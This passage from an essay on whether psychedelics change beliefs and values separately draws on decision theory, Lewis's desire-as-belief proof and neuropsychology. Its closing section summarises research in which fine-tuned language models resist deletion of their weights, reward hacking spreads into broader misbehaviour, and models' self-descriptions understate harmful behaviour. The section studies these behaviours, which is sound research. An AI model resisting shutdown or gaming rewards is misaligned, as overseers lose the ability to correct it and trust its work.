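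In a religious or political conversion, both effects might operate together, with the drug loosening a person's core beliefs and strengthening whatever the surroundings suggested in their place. If the surroundings offered a whole way of life, the person could take on its beliefs and priorities at once. But a drug that mainly strengthened existing priors would make people more committed to what they already believed and wanted. Researchers would then see little average change in beliefs or values, though perhaps a wider spread between people who began with opposite views.

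### A period of easier learning

The last group of explanations concerns the brain's capacity to rewire itself, called neuroplasticity. Blaise summarises animal studies in which psychedelics increased the growth of dendritic spines, the small bumps where nerve cells connect with one another. In 2023 Nardou and colleagues reported that psychedelics renewed social learning in mice. If something similar happens in people, the days or weeks of easier learning after a session might matter more than what happens during it.

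On this explanation, whether beliefs, values or both change would depend on what a person does in that time. Someone who spends the fortnight with a choir might come to care about singing and the other singers without adopting a new view of reality, while someone who spends it reading about panpsychism might change mainly her beliefs. Joint change would be common because people learn both in daily life, but researchers should be able to produce either kind of change alone. The changes should also build up after the session, which fits Zeifman's finding that volunteers' confidence in negative self-beliefs continued to fall.

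Letheby has objected that if plasticity were the main cause of the benefits, it wouldn't matter what the session felt like, yet mystical-type experiences predict benefit. Blaise adds that in the Johns Hopkins smoking pilot, the overall strength of the drug's effects was about the same in people who quit and people who didn't. That comparison is weak because so few participants were still smoking at six months. Letheby's objection also doesn't rule out a role for plasticity, because a more adaptable brain may learn partly from the intense experience itself.

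Human trials could separate the effects of a psychedelic session from the effects of what people do afterwards by measuring their beliefs and choices every few days for a month. Participants would be randomly assigned to different activities, such as volunteering at a food bank or attending talks on philosophy of mind. If the food bank group then gave more time or money and the philosophy group changed only their views, the period after the drug would explain much of what people now attribute to the session. The trials would need a placebo group doing the same activities, because people can also learn to care about a food bank by working in one without taking the drug.

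## How a changed belief alone can change what someone wants

A psychedelic session might change beliefs and values separately, or it might change one belief and the person might then work out the consequences. In the standard theory of rational choice, a change in a single belief can have large effects. An option's "expected value" is calculated by multiplying a number for how good or bad the person thinks each possible outcome is by that outcome's probability, then adding the results.

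### Two reasons to spare a tree

Suppose a woman is thinking of felling a tree that shades her vegetable garden. The extra light would be worth 5 units to her. If trees are conscious, felling it would harm a conscious being, which she counts as a loss of 100 units.

net value of felling = 5 − (probability that trees are conscious × cost of harming a conscious being)

Suppose a woman values cutting down a tree at +5 and harming a conscious being at −100. She thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that trees are conscious, so the expected value of cutting it down is 5 − 1 = +4, and she plans to do it. After a psychedelic retreat, she thinks the chance is 20 per cent. The expected value is now 5 − 20 = −15, so she leaves the tree alone. Her final values have not changed, since she still values harming a conscious being at −100. Sparing the tree has gained instrumental value because she now believes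 it serves something she already cared about.

Suppose instead the retreat leaves her belief at 1 per cent but makes her care ten times as much about conscious beings, so that harming one has a value of −1,000 to her. The net value of cutting the tree is 5 − (0.01 × 1,000) = −5, so she again leaves it alone, and a neighbour would see the same behaviour in both cases.

In *Supposition and Choice*, Collins (1996) distinguishes two kinds of change in expected value, using terms from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey. A change is "doxastic" if it comes from a change in the person's probabilities, and "valuational" if it comes from a change in how much the outcomes themselves matter to her.

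The size of a change in belief is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. With the cost at 100, the woman spares the tree once she thinks the chance of consciousness is above 5 per cent. A rise from 4 to 6 per cent would save the tree, but a rise from 20 to 60 per cent would change nothing because she would have spared it anyway. The modest rise in mind perception after psilocybin could therefore change how some people treat plants without affecting most people's behaviour.

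### Questions that separate the causes

Asking her whether she would still care if trees felt nothing can't distinguish the two versions of the story, because she should say no in both. If the probability of consciousness is zero, felling the tree is worth +5 however much she cares about conscious beings. A yes would suggest instead that she has come to care about trees for their own sake. The last row of the table represents this new final value by subtracting 10 from the worth of felling any tree, conscious or not.

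| What changed | Probability that trees are conscious | Cost of harming a conscious being | Net value of felling | Net value if her belief returns to 1% | Net value if she is sure trees feel nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 100 | +4 | +4 | +5 |
| Her belief about trees | 20% | 100 | −15 | +4 | +5 |
| Her concern for conscious beings | 1% | 1,000 | −5 | −5 | +5 |
| Her concern for trees themselves | 1% | 100 | −6 | −6 | −5 |

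Correcting the belief is more informative, provided it returns to its original level and not to zero. She would then get out the saw again if only her belief had changed, but not if she had come to care more.

Her other choices would also help distinguish a new belief from a change in how much she cares. If she cares ten times as much about conscious beings, she should also treat mice differently, since she never doubted that mice are conscious. If a mousetrap were worth 300 units to her, she would have set it before the retreat (300 − 100 = +200) but not afterwards (300 − 1,000 = −700). A new belief about trees would not change how she treats mice. This check doesn't require her to guess what she would do in an imaginary situation, which people often get wrong.

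Correcting a belief about consciousness is hard in practice, because nobody can prove that a tree feels nothing. Suppose a woman leaves a psychedelic session thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that a tree is conscious. Researchers could give her arguments against this, for instance that plants have no nerve cells, and then ask her for the probability again. If her answer were still 20 per cent, they could not tell from her continued concern for the tree whether her values had changed too. They would also need to do this soon after the session. If she spent a year watering the tree because she thought it was conscious, she might grow fond of it and go on caring about it even after she stopped believing that.

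The best-known psychedelic studies of beliefs and values did not separate changes in what people want that come from new beliefs from those that come from new values. Their ratings of mind perception, nature relatedness, authoritarianism and life changes include no questions about what a person would want if a particular belief were true. The researchers also did not report trying to correct a new belief to see whether a new concern would remain. Adding a few such questions before and after the dose would take little effort.

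### Whether a belief can move someone by itself

The tree calculation represents beliefs and values separately, as a probability and a cost. This fits the Humean view that they are distinct states and that action needs both. The philosopher David Lewis defended this view. In *Desire as belief*, a reprint of a 1988 essay, Lewis (1999) writes that "we are disposed to do what will serve our desires according to our beliefs".

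Lewis begins with a case that seems to count against his view. A university department must choose between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend, fair-minded and easy to work with, while Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, all things considered. You seem to have acted on a belief against your desire. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold. You look forward to having Neiss as a colleague, but you also want to hire the best candidate, even though the thought gives you no such pleasure.

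A Humean would likewise say that the woman always wanted not to harm conscious beings, but that this desire had no bearing on her garden until she thought the tree might be conscious. An anti-Humean would say that her belief that felling the tree is wrong can motivate her without a separate desire.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), the Humean view is probably still dominant. Its defenders include Michael Smith and Peter Railton, and Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, argues for a strong version on which desire is necessary for action. Thomas Nagel, John McDowell, Mark Platts, David McNaughton, Jonathan Dancy, Thomas Scanlon and Russ Shafer-Landau reject it but disagree about what should replace it. Some anti-Humeans think a moral belief motivates directly, while others think it produces a desire, which then motivates. Some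 who work on virtue think only a belief that is part of a full understanding of how to live can motivate. On all these views, someone who isn't moved has failed to grasp something, much as a defender of inseparability would say of the unmoved smoker.

A more radical option is the besire, a word J. E. J. Altham coined in the 1980s for a single state that is both a belief and a desire. Philosophers often discuss McDowell's and McNaughton's views under this heading. The usual candidates are moral judgements, such as the judgement that you ought to visit your aunt. This seems to be a belief, since you could be mistaken, but it also seems to motivate you to go.

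Smith argues that besires, states that are both beliefs and desires, are incoherent. If you see that a window is open, a belief that it is shut tends to disappear, but a desire for it to be shut tends to persist and lead you to shut it. A besire would have to both disappear and persist, which no state could do.

The argument works only if the state is a belief and a desire about the same thing, and a besire need not be. The judgement about your aunt is a belief that visiting is right and a desire to visit. Seeing that you haven't visited gives you no reason to drop the belief, so the state doesn't have to both disappear and persist. Smith's account of belief and desire also has exceptions. David Sobel and David Copp point to a basketball fan who stops wanting his team to win as soon as it starts losing. His desire disappears when the facts go against it, as a belief should.

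A besire, a single state that is both a belief and a desire, would have to come and go as a whole. People in a deep depression sometimes describe losing all inclination to do something, such as visit an aunt, while still believing that they ought to do it. If that can happen, judgement and motivation are separate states. Someone who believes in besires has to say that the depressed person's judgement has changed too, and needs evidence for this beyond the fact that the person stays at home.

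### Lewis's proof

Lewis thought he could use mathematics to refute one kind of anti-Humeanism, the claim that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. In his 1988 essay and a simpler version from 1996, he argues that nobody can follow this rule and also learn from evidence in the normal way.

Let A be any claim, such as "the council will spare the old oak". V(A) is how much a person wants A to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(A) is how probable she thinks A is. A° (pronounced "A-halo") is the claim that A would be good. P(A° | A) is the probability of A° given that A is true.

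1. Assume that desire always equals belief in goodness, so V(A) = P(A°).
2. Suppose she learns that A is true. Her belief that A is good becomes P(A° | A). The rule still applies, so her desire for A must now equal P(A° | A).
3. Learning that A is true should not change how much she values A. V(A) is already an average over the ways A could come true, weighted by how likely each is if A is true, so the news leaves the weights as they were.
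4. Her desire before the news was P(A°) and her desire after it is P(A° | A). If the two must be equal, then P(A° | A) = P(A°). In other words, whether A is true must have no bearing on whether A is good.
5. Ordinary learning can destroy that equality, even in someone who starts out with it.

The fifth step is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 50% chance that the council will spare the oak and a 50% chance that sparing it would be good, and she sees no link between the two. A friend who knows whether each is true tells her only that at least one is.

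| | Before | After the friend's message |
|---|---|---|
| The council spares the oak, and that is good | 25% | 33.3% |
| The council spares the oak, and that is not good | 25% | 33.3% |
| The council fells the oak, and sparing it would have been good | 25% | 33.3% |
| The council fells the oak, and sparing it would not have been good | 25% | 0% |
| Probability that sparing the oak is good | 50% | 66.7% |
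| Probability that sparing it is good, given that the council spares it | 50% | 50% |

The message rules out the fourth possibility, and the other three share its probability equally. The rule in step 1 now sets her desire for the oak to be spared at 0.667. If she later hears that the council has spared the oak, the rule lowers her desire to 0.5, although under step 3 the news should not change it.

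Lewis concludes that we have to give up either the rule or the normal way of learning from evidence, and he gives up the rule. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) say that anyone who kept the rule would be unable to change their mind rationally. They add that weakening the rule, so that desire only roughly matches belief in goodness, doesn't help because the gap between the two probabilities can be wide.

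### Replies to Lewis

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, answered the 1988 essay by changing the rule. As Campbell (2017) explains in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, Price equates desire with the probability that A is good *given that A is true*. In the example this probability starts at 50 per cent, and neither the friend's message nor hearing that the council has spared the oak changes it, so the contradiction disappears.

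Lewis replied in 1996 that Price's rule amounts to desiring A according to how likely A makes an objectively good outcome. If so, rational people with the same evidence and the same starting assumptions would have to want the same things. Lewis accepted that this was a form of anti-Humeanism, but "not the right form". Campbell reads Lewis as looking for a weaker form that lets such people want different things. Campbell answers that what counts as good could differ between people, so two people with identical beliefs about the facts could still want different things. This saves the rule but weakens it, because it no longer implies that everyone who knew the facts would agree about what to want.

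Step 3 has attracted the most criticism. Byrne and Hájek (1997) suggest in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* that anti-Humeans could avoid this step by adopting causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about, not by what it is a sign of. Suppose you find in your diary a hospital appointment you don't remember making. The appointment can't make you ill, but it is a sign that you may be, so you now expect a worse outcome from going than you would have yesterday. On the causal theory, then, learning that A is true can change how much you value A, and step 4 no longer follows.

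Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, doubts that this is enough. He shows that a similar contradiction returns if rational people also match their expectations to the objective chances, as many decision theorists think they should. Collins proves that the rule can hold on one version of the causal theory. In that version, supposing that A is true means moving the probability of each situation in which A is false to the most similar situation in which A is true. Williams accepts that Lewis's argument doesn't apply to that version, but he objects to the version for other reasons. He thinks a weaker point in the argument is the assumption that a rational person could learn anything at all. It isn't obvious that anybody could receive the friend's strange message and nothing else.

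Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, also object to the message because it mixes fact and value. They describe each possible world as a pair of all the plain facts and all the truths about what is good. If a person's beliefs about the two are independent, learning a plain fact never changes her beliefs about goodness, and the equality in step 4 still holds. If these beliefs are connected, learning that A is true may well tell her something about whether A is good, and step 3 is no longer plausible. Either way, they argue, Lewis has not refuted the rule.

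The tree in the garden shows why the rule needs a restriction. Whether felling it is good depends on whether it is conscious, which is a matter of fact, so new evidence about trees changes her view of felling it. Bradley and List think the most defensible form of the rule covers only fully specified outcomes, such as felling a conscious tree with everything else about the world filled in. Her desire to fell the tree is then an average over such outcomes. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, similarly proposes that rational people want everything according to its expected goodness. He holds that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this, and it doesn't conflict with decision theory. The −15 in the tree example can be read as the expected goodness of felling the tree.

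Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, go further and argue that step 3 contradicts the theory Lewis was using. In Jeffrey's version, how much a person desires something is roughly how welcome the news of it would be, and something already certain is no longer news. Someone who longs for a letter, for example, stops longing for it once it arrives. They still reject the simple rule that Lewis attacked, but on other grounds. They defend a version with many degrees of goodness, in which the content of a claim like "A is good" can change with the person's beliefs. Hájek and Pettit take a similar position, letting "good" depend on the state of mind of whoever is judging. Lewis had foreseen a move like this and thought it would let his opponents win too easily.

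The replies weaken the proof as a defence of Hume, because it refutes one simple equation but does not rule out several similar ones. Bradley and Stefánsson also point out that the equation is not the exact opposite of Hume's view. It describes what a rational person's desires should be, and Smith, a leading Humean, allows that rationality may require certain desires to accompany certain beliefs.

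We can also learn little from the proof about people on psilocybin. Byrne and Hájek suggest, among other things, that it applies only to ideal reasoners, who revise their beliefs in exact proportion to the evidence as it comes in. If a drug makes a volunteer believe that the universe is conscious, she has not revised her beliefs in this way. Researchers would have to observe whether her wants change with her new belief.

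### When the feeling comes first

A change can also start with what someone cares about. Suppose the woman spends her session under the tree and comes home feeling very tender toward it. When a friend asks why she has put the saw away, "I've grown fond of it" seems a weak reason because the tomatoes are dying in the shade. So she says that trees are aware of us, and after repeating this to a few more people, she believes it. Her answers on a questionnaire would look just like those of someone who first came to believe that trees are aware and then spared one as a result.

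Correcting the belief should show whether her concern rests on it. If it does, the concern should go when the belief goes. If she adopted the belief to explain a feeling she already had, the feeling will stay, and she will probably find another justification for it, perhaps that the roots hold up the bank. Similarly, a father who can't stand his daughter's boyfriend may complain that the young man has no job, then complain about the hours when he finds one.

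A feeling can be evidence. A vet may feel uneasy about a dog before she can say why, because she has noticed something in how it stands. She is right to be careful, because she feels this unease more often with dogs that bite. But if a drug would have made someone feel tender towards a tree whether or not the tree was conscious, their tenderness after the session is no evidence about the tree. The person's probability that the tree is conscious should then have stayed at 1 per cent.

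Humeans can accept that beliefs and desires influence each other. As Hájek and Pettit explain, Hume denied that there are *necessary* connections between them. This allows a desire to cause a belief, just as a fall can cause a bruise even though the fall and the bruise are different things.

Researchers could test whether feelings change beliefs by changing a feeling without giving people new information. They could ask volunteers to look after a sapling for a month, give a comparison group an indoor task of the same length, and ask both groups before and after whether trees can have conscious experience. If belief in tree consciousness rose only in the sapling group, fondness would probably be the cause. Giving half of each group psilocybin and the other half a placebo would then show whether the drug makes people turn feelings into beliefs more readily.

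## What joint change can show about separability

Beliefs can change what people want, and feelings can change what they believe. The two would therefore often change together after a psychedelic session even if they were entirely distinct. How far joint change counts against separability depends on what "separable" means, and people who use the word may have any of four claims in mind:

1. A system could know something without caring about it. The system need not be a human brain, and it need not exist yet.
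2. Some intervention on a real human brain changes what a person knows or what she cares about, but not both.
3. The brain has separate mechanisms for knowing and for caring.
4. In practice, what people know and what they care about usually vary independently.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. The heart and lungs are separate organs, but heart rate and breathing both rise with exertion, so they seldom vary independently in daily life. A pill can still slow the heart and leave breathing much the same.

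Joint change after psilocybin has no bearing on whether some system could know without caring, because one case of two things changing together doesn't show what else is possible. It also doesn't refute the claim that some intervention changes one alone. Flu reduces both appetite and concentration, but a stomach ulcer can reduce appetite without affecting concentration. To refute the claim, researchers would have to show that no drug, injury or conversation changes knowing without also changing caring, or the reverse.

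The argument from psychedelics to inseparability therefore has a gap, because its first premise is about what some intervention *could* do and its second is only about what psychedelics do. The conclusion would follow only if the second premise were that *no* intervention can change beliefs or values alone.

Joint change can be evidence about whether beliefs and values are separable, even if it isn't proof. It bears most directly on whether they usually vary independently, since each intervention studied adds a case. It also bears on whether their mechanisms are separate, but how strongly depends on how likely joint change would be even if the mechanisms were separate.

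Suppose a researcher thinks that shared and separate mechanisms are equally likely, and expects a psilocybin session to change beliefs, values or both. She puts the chance that both change at 90 per cent if they share a mechanism and, because the drug acts on so much of the brain, at 60 per cent if they don't. (These numbers are invented.) If she sees both change, her probability for a shared mechanism should rise from 50 per cent to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent. If she sees only one of them change, her probability for separate mechanisms should rise from 50 per cent to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1), or 80 per cent, which is three times as large a shift.

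The result depends mostly on the 60 per cent figure, which is high because psilocybin has broad effects. If she used an intervention narrow enough that separate mechanisms would both change only 10 per cent of the time, joint change would raise her probability for a shared mechanism to 90 per cent.

### Four deficits and one artery

Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, have good reason to be wary of symptoms that occur together. In the 1920s the Austrian neurologist Josef Gerstmann began to describe patients who could not write or do sums, confused left with right, and could not tell their own fingers apart. The damage was typically in the left parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain.

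The four deficits may occur together because the abilities depend on neighbouring patches of cortex, or on bundles of nerve fibres that run close together, so one blocked artery can damage them all. They could also come from the loss of a single ability, such as a mental map of the hand, since children count on their fingers, people write with them, and many of us learn left from right by our hands. But some patients have one or two of the four deficits without the rest, which is easier to explain if the functions are distinct.

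Tim Shallice's 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* is a standard defence of giving dissociations more weight than associations. A hundred more patients with all four deficits would hardly help decide between the two explanations of Gerstmann syndrome, but one patient who writes fluently and can no longer subtract would count against the view that writing and arithmetic depend on the same ability.

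Psilocybin resembles the blocked artery in this respect. The receptors it acts on are spread across much of the cortex, so the drug could easily act on both beliefs and values even if the brain had a separate mechanism for each. The preparation and the setting might also change beliefs or values without the drug.

### Dissociations and their critics

A single dissociation can mislead too. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes Karl Lashley's experiments, in which he damaged the brains of rats that had learned to run mazes. Destroying more than about 15 per cent of the cortex seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze, while a rat that had lost as much as half could still run a simple one. The ability to run the complex maze was just more vulnerable to damage, so the result doesn't show that rats have one brain system for simple mazes and another for complex ones.

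Beliefs and values could differ in the same way. If a session changed people's views about consciousness but not what they cared about, that might be because values take a stronger intervention to change.

In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stronger test, which he called double dissociation. One patient fails at task II but not at task I, and a second patient, with damage elsewhere, shows the reverse. The second patient rules out the explanation that task II is just more easily impaired. For beliefs and values, the equivalent would be one intervention that changes beliefs but not values, and another that changes values but not beliefs.

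Memory research shows why the reverse case matters. After surgery on both sides of his brain, the patient known as HM could hold a few numbers in mind but could not store new events in long-term memory. Davies notes that this fits a model in which every memory passes through the short-term store to reach the long-term one, so long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs and more. Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington later described the reverse case, a patient known as KF who could repeat back only a digit or two but learned new material normally over longer periods. That model can't easily explain KF's pattern.

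The smoker who knows the risks and does not care is like HM. Her case fits the view that caring about a danger requires knowing about it and something more. The counterpart to KF would be someone who loses the knowledge but keeps the concern. For example, a man with advanced dementia may no longer know that the woman beside him is his wife, yet be calm only when she is there.

Teuber wrote that "conclusive proof" required double dissociation, and critics have attacked that idea ever since. Davies lists Dunn and Kirsner's *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003) among the influential papers that question inferences from double dissociation. Other challenges come from connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple linked units and offers possible explanations that don't require separate modules. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes how researchers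 systematically damaged a simple electrical system whose parts they knew. It concludes that double dissociations typically will not reveal how such a system divides into modules.

A single process can produce a double dissociation. Suppose that increasing the process from a middle level changes only beliefs, and decreasing it changes only values. If one drug increases it and another decreases it, the two drugs would show a perfect double dissociation even though both act on the same process.

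Kadlec and van Rooij endorse a stricter test from a framework that Dunn and Kirsner published in 1988. The test looks for a "reversed association", in which two scores rise together between some conditions and move in opposite directions between others. Suppose drug A raises a belief score by 3 and a value score by 2, compared with placebo, while drug B raises the belief score by 1 and the value score by 4. Both scores rise from placebo to drug A, but from drug A to drug B, the belief score falls and the value score rises. If each score always responds to a given process in a consistent direction, a single process can't produce both changes, so at least two must be at work.

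Davies accepts that a double dissociation doesn't entail separate modules, but he thinks entailment is an unfair standard because no evidence in any science entails the theory that explains it. Researchers infer separate modules when these are the best explanation of all the evidence, and a better explanation can replace this one later.

This dispute is about mechanisms. It matters much less to the claim that some intervention changes knowledge or concern alone, because a dissociation would show this directly, without any inference about hidden structure. One case would be enough, provided the measurements were good enough to show that the other one of the two had not changed.

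### The same 59 patients

Testing whether psychedelics can change beliefs and values separately calls for data from people who answered questions about both. The trial that compared psilocybin with escitalopram for depression is the best available, because it assigned patients at random and measured several outcomes in the same 59 people.

| Outcome | Change with psilocybin (30 patients) | Change with escitalopram (29 patients) | Difference between the groups |
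|---|---|---|---|
| Non-physicalist beliefs | up 0.45 standard deviations | up 0.2 standard deviations, not significant | p = 0.041, one-tailed |
| Authoritarianism, from 1 to 5 | down 0.03 points | down 0.06 points | p = 0.739 |
| Openness, from 1 to 5 | up 0.23 points | up 0.28 points | not significant |

At first sight, the patients' view of reality changed after psilocybin but their politics didn't. That would be a problem for the view that a change in outlook also changes a person's values.

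But, as with the Johns Hopkins openness result, finding one significant change and one non-significant change does not show that the two differ. Simonsson and colleagues report the spread of individual changes in authoritarianism, which allows a rough comparison. In the psilocybin group, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.44 standard deviations to a rise of about 0.31. For the shift in non-physicalist beliefs that Timmermann and colleagues report, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8 standard deviations. A true change of 0.3 standard deviations on both questionnaires, away from physicalism and away from authoritarianism, would be compatible with everything in the table.

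A direct test would compare the gap between 0.45 and 0.07 with what chance would produce. If the two changes were unrelated across patients, the p-value would be about 0.15. It would fall below 0.05 only if the changes correlated at about 0.5 or more, with the patients whose view of reality moved most also tending to move most in their politics. The averages would therefore differ convincingly only if the individual changes were correlated, which is what someone who doubts separability would predict.

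The questionnaires also differ in reliability. The nine-statement score for non-physicalist beliefs reached 0.86 in the ceremony survey, well above the authoritarianism questionnaire, although the patients answered a shorter version. A less reliable questionnaire tends to make the same true change look smaller. Because the authoritarianism statements mix beliefs with values, even a clear difference would not have cleanly separated a change in beliefs from a change in values.

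Researchers with access to the data could learn more by plotting each patient's change in one outcome against their change in the other. Timmermann and colleagues did this for two more closely related outcomes, both mostly beliefs. Patients who moved further from physicalism after psilocybin also came to agree more with statements about a unifying spiritual principle, while the escitalopram group showed no such link. Plotting change in beliefs against change in authoritarianism, or better still in something the patients chose to do, would show whether the people whose beliefs changed were the ones whose priorities changed.

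Other trials contain similar contrasts. At King's College London, reported concern for others rose while empathy scores did not, and in the Johns Hopkins prospective study mind perception rose while materialism stayed level. If every such contrast counted as a dissociation between mechanisms, concern for others would be separate from empathy, and beliefs about what has a mind would be separate from beliefs about materialism. Different questionnaires commonly give different results in psychology, so any one contrast is weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

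### Rare, even if possible

Someone who doubts separability has a much stronger position if they claim that beliefs and values rarely change separately, rather than that they never can. Brains learn by adjusting connections, and any one connection may serve many purposes. If no part of the brain stores only goals, then any change deep enough to alter how a person sees the world will probably also alter what seems worth doing in it. Psilocybin would be typical in this respect, since emigrating, losing a parent, joining a church and having a child all change people's beliefs and priorities at once. On this view, changing one alone would take a very precise intervention, which is rare in ordinary life.

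This position also explains why the evidence for dissociations is so poor. When researchers find that either beliefs or values stayed the same, the confidence interval usually includes a modest change, which a finer measure might have detected.

People learn small things all day without any visible change in what they care about. A commuter who finds out that her train now leaves at 8.10 wants to be on the platform at a different time, but only this instrumental value has changed, not her reason for travelling. It is plausible that worldviews rarely change without values changing too, but implausible that the same holds for everyday beliefs like train times. The psychedelic studies measured only changes in worldview.

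Dopamine drugs are a more direct counterexample. Some people with Parkinson's disease take dopamine agonists, which mimic the dopamine their brains lack, and a minority begin to gamble compulsively, including people who had rarely gambled before. The urge often fades when doctors lower the dose. Patients have described knowing that they were ruining their families while they kept betting. A distorted sense of the odds may have played some part, but they seem to have still understood the harm even as their wants changed.

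### The same dispute about AI

Writers on AI have a version of the separability claim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. People concerned about AI safety use it to argue that a system would not come to share human values just by being very capable.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, so joint change in human volunteers can't refute it. Critics tend to argue instead about how entangled knowledge and values are in existing systems, as in *Orthogonality is expensive* and Heylighen's account of language models. Both could be right about those systems while Bostrom is right about what could exist. The critics' point still matters in practice because engineers work with existing systems.

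Entanglement between knowledge and goals is not much comfort, because even if they always changed together, they could change for the worse. A critic who wants to conclude that smarter systems will be kinder has to show that learning more leads to particular values, and entanglement alone doesn't show that.

Researchers can run experiments on language models that they cannot run on people. They know what went into the training, can return to an identical copy of the model, and can ask it the same question a hundred times. Many of these experiments use fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of examples. Here, a model's "belief" or "preference" means a consistent pattern in its answers and choices, whether or not anything else lies behind it.

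*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) offers the best support for the view that broad change is the norm. The researchers fine-tuned models to show a behaviour, such as acting unsafely, in one domain, then measured how often it appeared there and in other domains. When they converted both rates to positions on a bell curve (so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1), the results fell close to a straight line, which was roughly the same for models of different sizes and families. Shorter or gentler training mostly moved a model down the line, so the behaviour spread less only because the model had learned it less well.

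When researchers fine-tuned only the later layers of a model, it learned the unsafe behaviour strongly in the trained domain but showed less of it elsewhere. Most interventions on these models changed a lot at once, but this more targeted one changed less, as we would expect if separable change is rare but not impossible.

### Models trained on claims about themselves

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models (2026)* describes a small experiment that superficially resembles the psychedelic studies. The researchers fine-tuned five models on statements about what the model is. One version learned that it was its weights, the stored numbers that determine its output ("I am my parameters, and I end when that tensor no longer exists"). Others learned that they were the particular running copy, the family of related models, a goal or a set of preferences. The training data contained no preferences,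 intentions or actions.

The researchers then compared each version's choices with those of the untrained model. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| What the model learned it was | Rejects a step that would end it | Ranks it first | Chooses to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its weights | +45 | +74 | +54 |
| The running copy | +52 | +45 | +32 |
| Its family of models | +27 | +55 | +71 |
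| Its goal | +8 | +46 | +11 |
| Its preferences | +24 | +4 | +26 |

Across all five models, 72 of the 75 comparisons went in the predicted direction. A model that had learned it was its weights more often declined when a maintainer proposed to delete them, although nothing in its training had shown it doing so. (The last column is a looser test for the running copy and the family, because neither was itself among the things the model could keep.)

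The intervention was narrow, and it changed both what the models stated about themselves and what they chose. By the reasoning about narrow interventions, this should be fairly strong evidence of a shared mechanism. But the pattern of choices suggests that the models may already have tended to protect whatever they took themselves to be, and that the training changed only what that was. They did not become more protective in general. For things other than the one they had learned to identify with, 14 of the 20 changes were towards accepting the step that would end them. Similarly, the woman who spares a tree once she thinks it may be conscious has an old concern and a new belief about where it applies.

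*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them (2026)* reports a second experiment, in the opposite direction, that fine-tuned three models on reactions while telling them to act as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. The models then tended to endorse the underlying belief on a questionnaire. They still did so as ordinary assistants or with no instructions, but the shift was 44 to 88 per cent as large.

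The training also changed behaviour on tasks unrelated to the questionnaire. Some changes, such as those in the models' confidence and how readily they gave up on hard problems, depended only on whether the belief was positive or negative. This recalls the suggestion that many psychedelic changes happen through mood. Factual accuracy, the control, differed by at most 2.5 points between positive and negative beliefs in two of the models, and was 1.5 to 5.5 points lower with negative beliefs in the third. So in two of the three models, outlook and behaviour changed while factual knowledge stayed nearly level. Lashley's rats are a reason for caution, since facts may be harder to change than attitudes.

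The closest parallel to the psychedelic findings comes from steering rather than fine-tuning. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, recorded the internal activity of three models as they affirmed or denied being conscious. To steer the models, the researchers added the average difference between the two to the models' activity while they answered other questions. With steering, the models rated their own consciousness and that of other things much higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows these ratings beside the average answers of 500 Americans.

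| Mind attributed to | Before steering | With steering | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-human animals | 4.04 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Natural things other than animals | 2.26 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 6.82 | 1.86 |

Belief in God and in the supernatural also rose. The models' answers to 95 items from a long-running American survey, on subjects including religion, moral values and hope, moved closer to people's answers. On a scale from −1 to 1, steering raised the models' average rating of how much control they had over their lives from 0.10 to 0.46, compared with a human average of 0.54.

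Mind perception, spirituality and values therefore changed together after a single intervention, much as they seem to in some accounts of psilocybin. The claim that steering "restores" human beliefs is only partly right, because the models had been close to the human average for chatbots, technology and natural things and ended far above it. The change in values may also only reflect the models becoming generally more cheerful or agreeable, since Kim and colleagues note that steering moved answers in a positive direction across all the survey items. One result against this explanation is that the mind the models attributed to humans hardly changed, from 7.00 to 7.11, although it had room to rise.

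In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the models' stated views about which things have minds changed along with their answers about values, but their scores on tests of working out what other people think did not change significantly. This is joint change if "knowing" means holding a view about consciousness, and a dissociation if it means being able to tell what someone believes.

All these results rest heavily on what models state or choose in text, which there is some reason to distrust. *Strangers to Themselves (2026)* reports that when a model describes how it would act, the description fits AI assistants in general rather than that model. The descriptions also understate harmful behaviour compared with the same model's predictions about a generic agent. Training a model to describe itself accurately is also a problem, because it teaches the model about its behaviour before that training.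 The Life Changes Inventory raised a similar doubt about people's descriptions of themselves.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that a model's stated attitudes can change without its wider behaviour changing to match. They added documents to a model's training that presented reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task, as acceptable. The model went on to describe reward hacking favourably and to approve of its own examples. The researchers hoped this would prevent a known side effect, in which models that learn to cheat on tasks also start misbehaving in many other ways. However, the model still misbehaved broadly after learning to reward hack, whereas telling it during that training that reward hacking was acceptable did prevent the problem. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create new associations quite predictably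 but struggle to override old ones.

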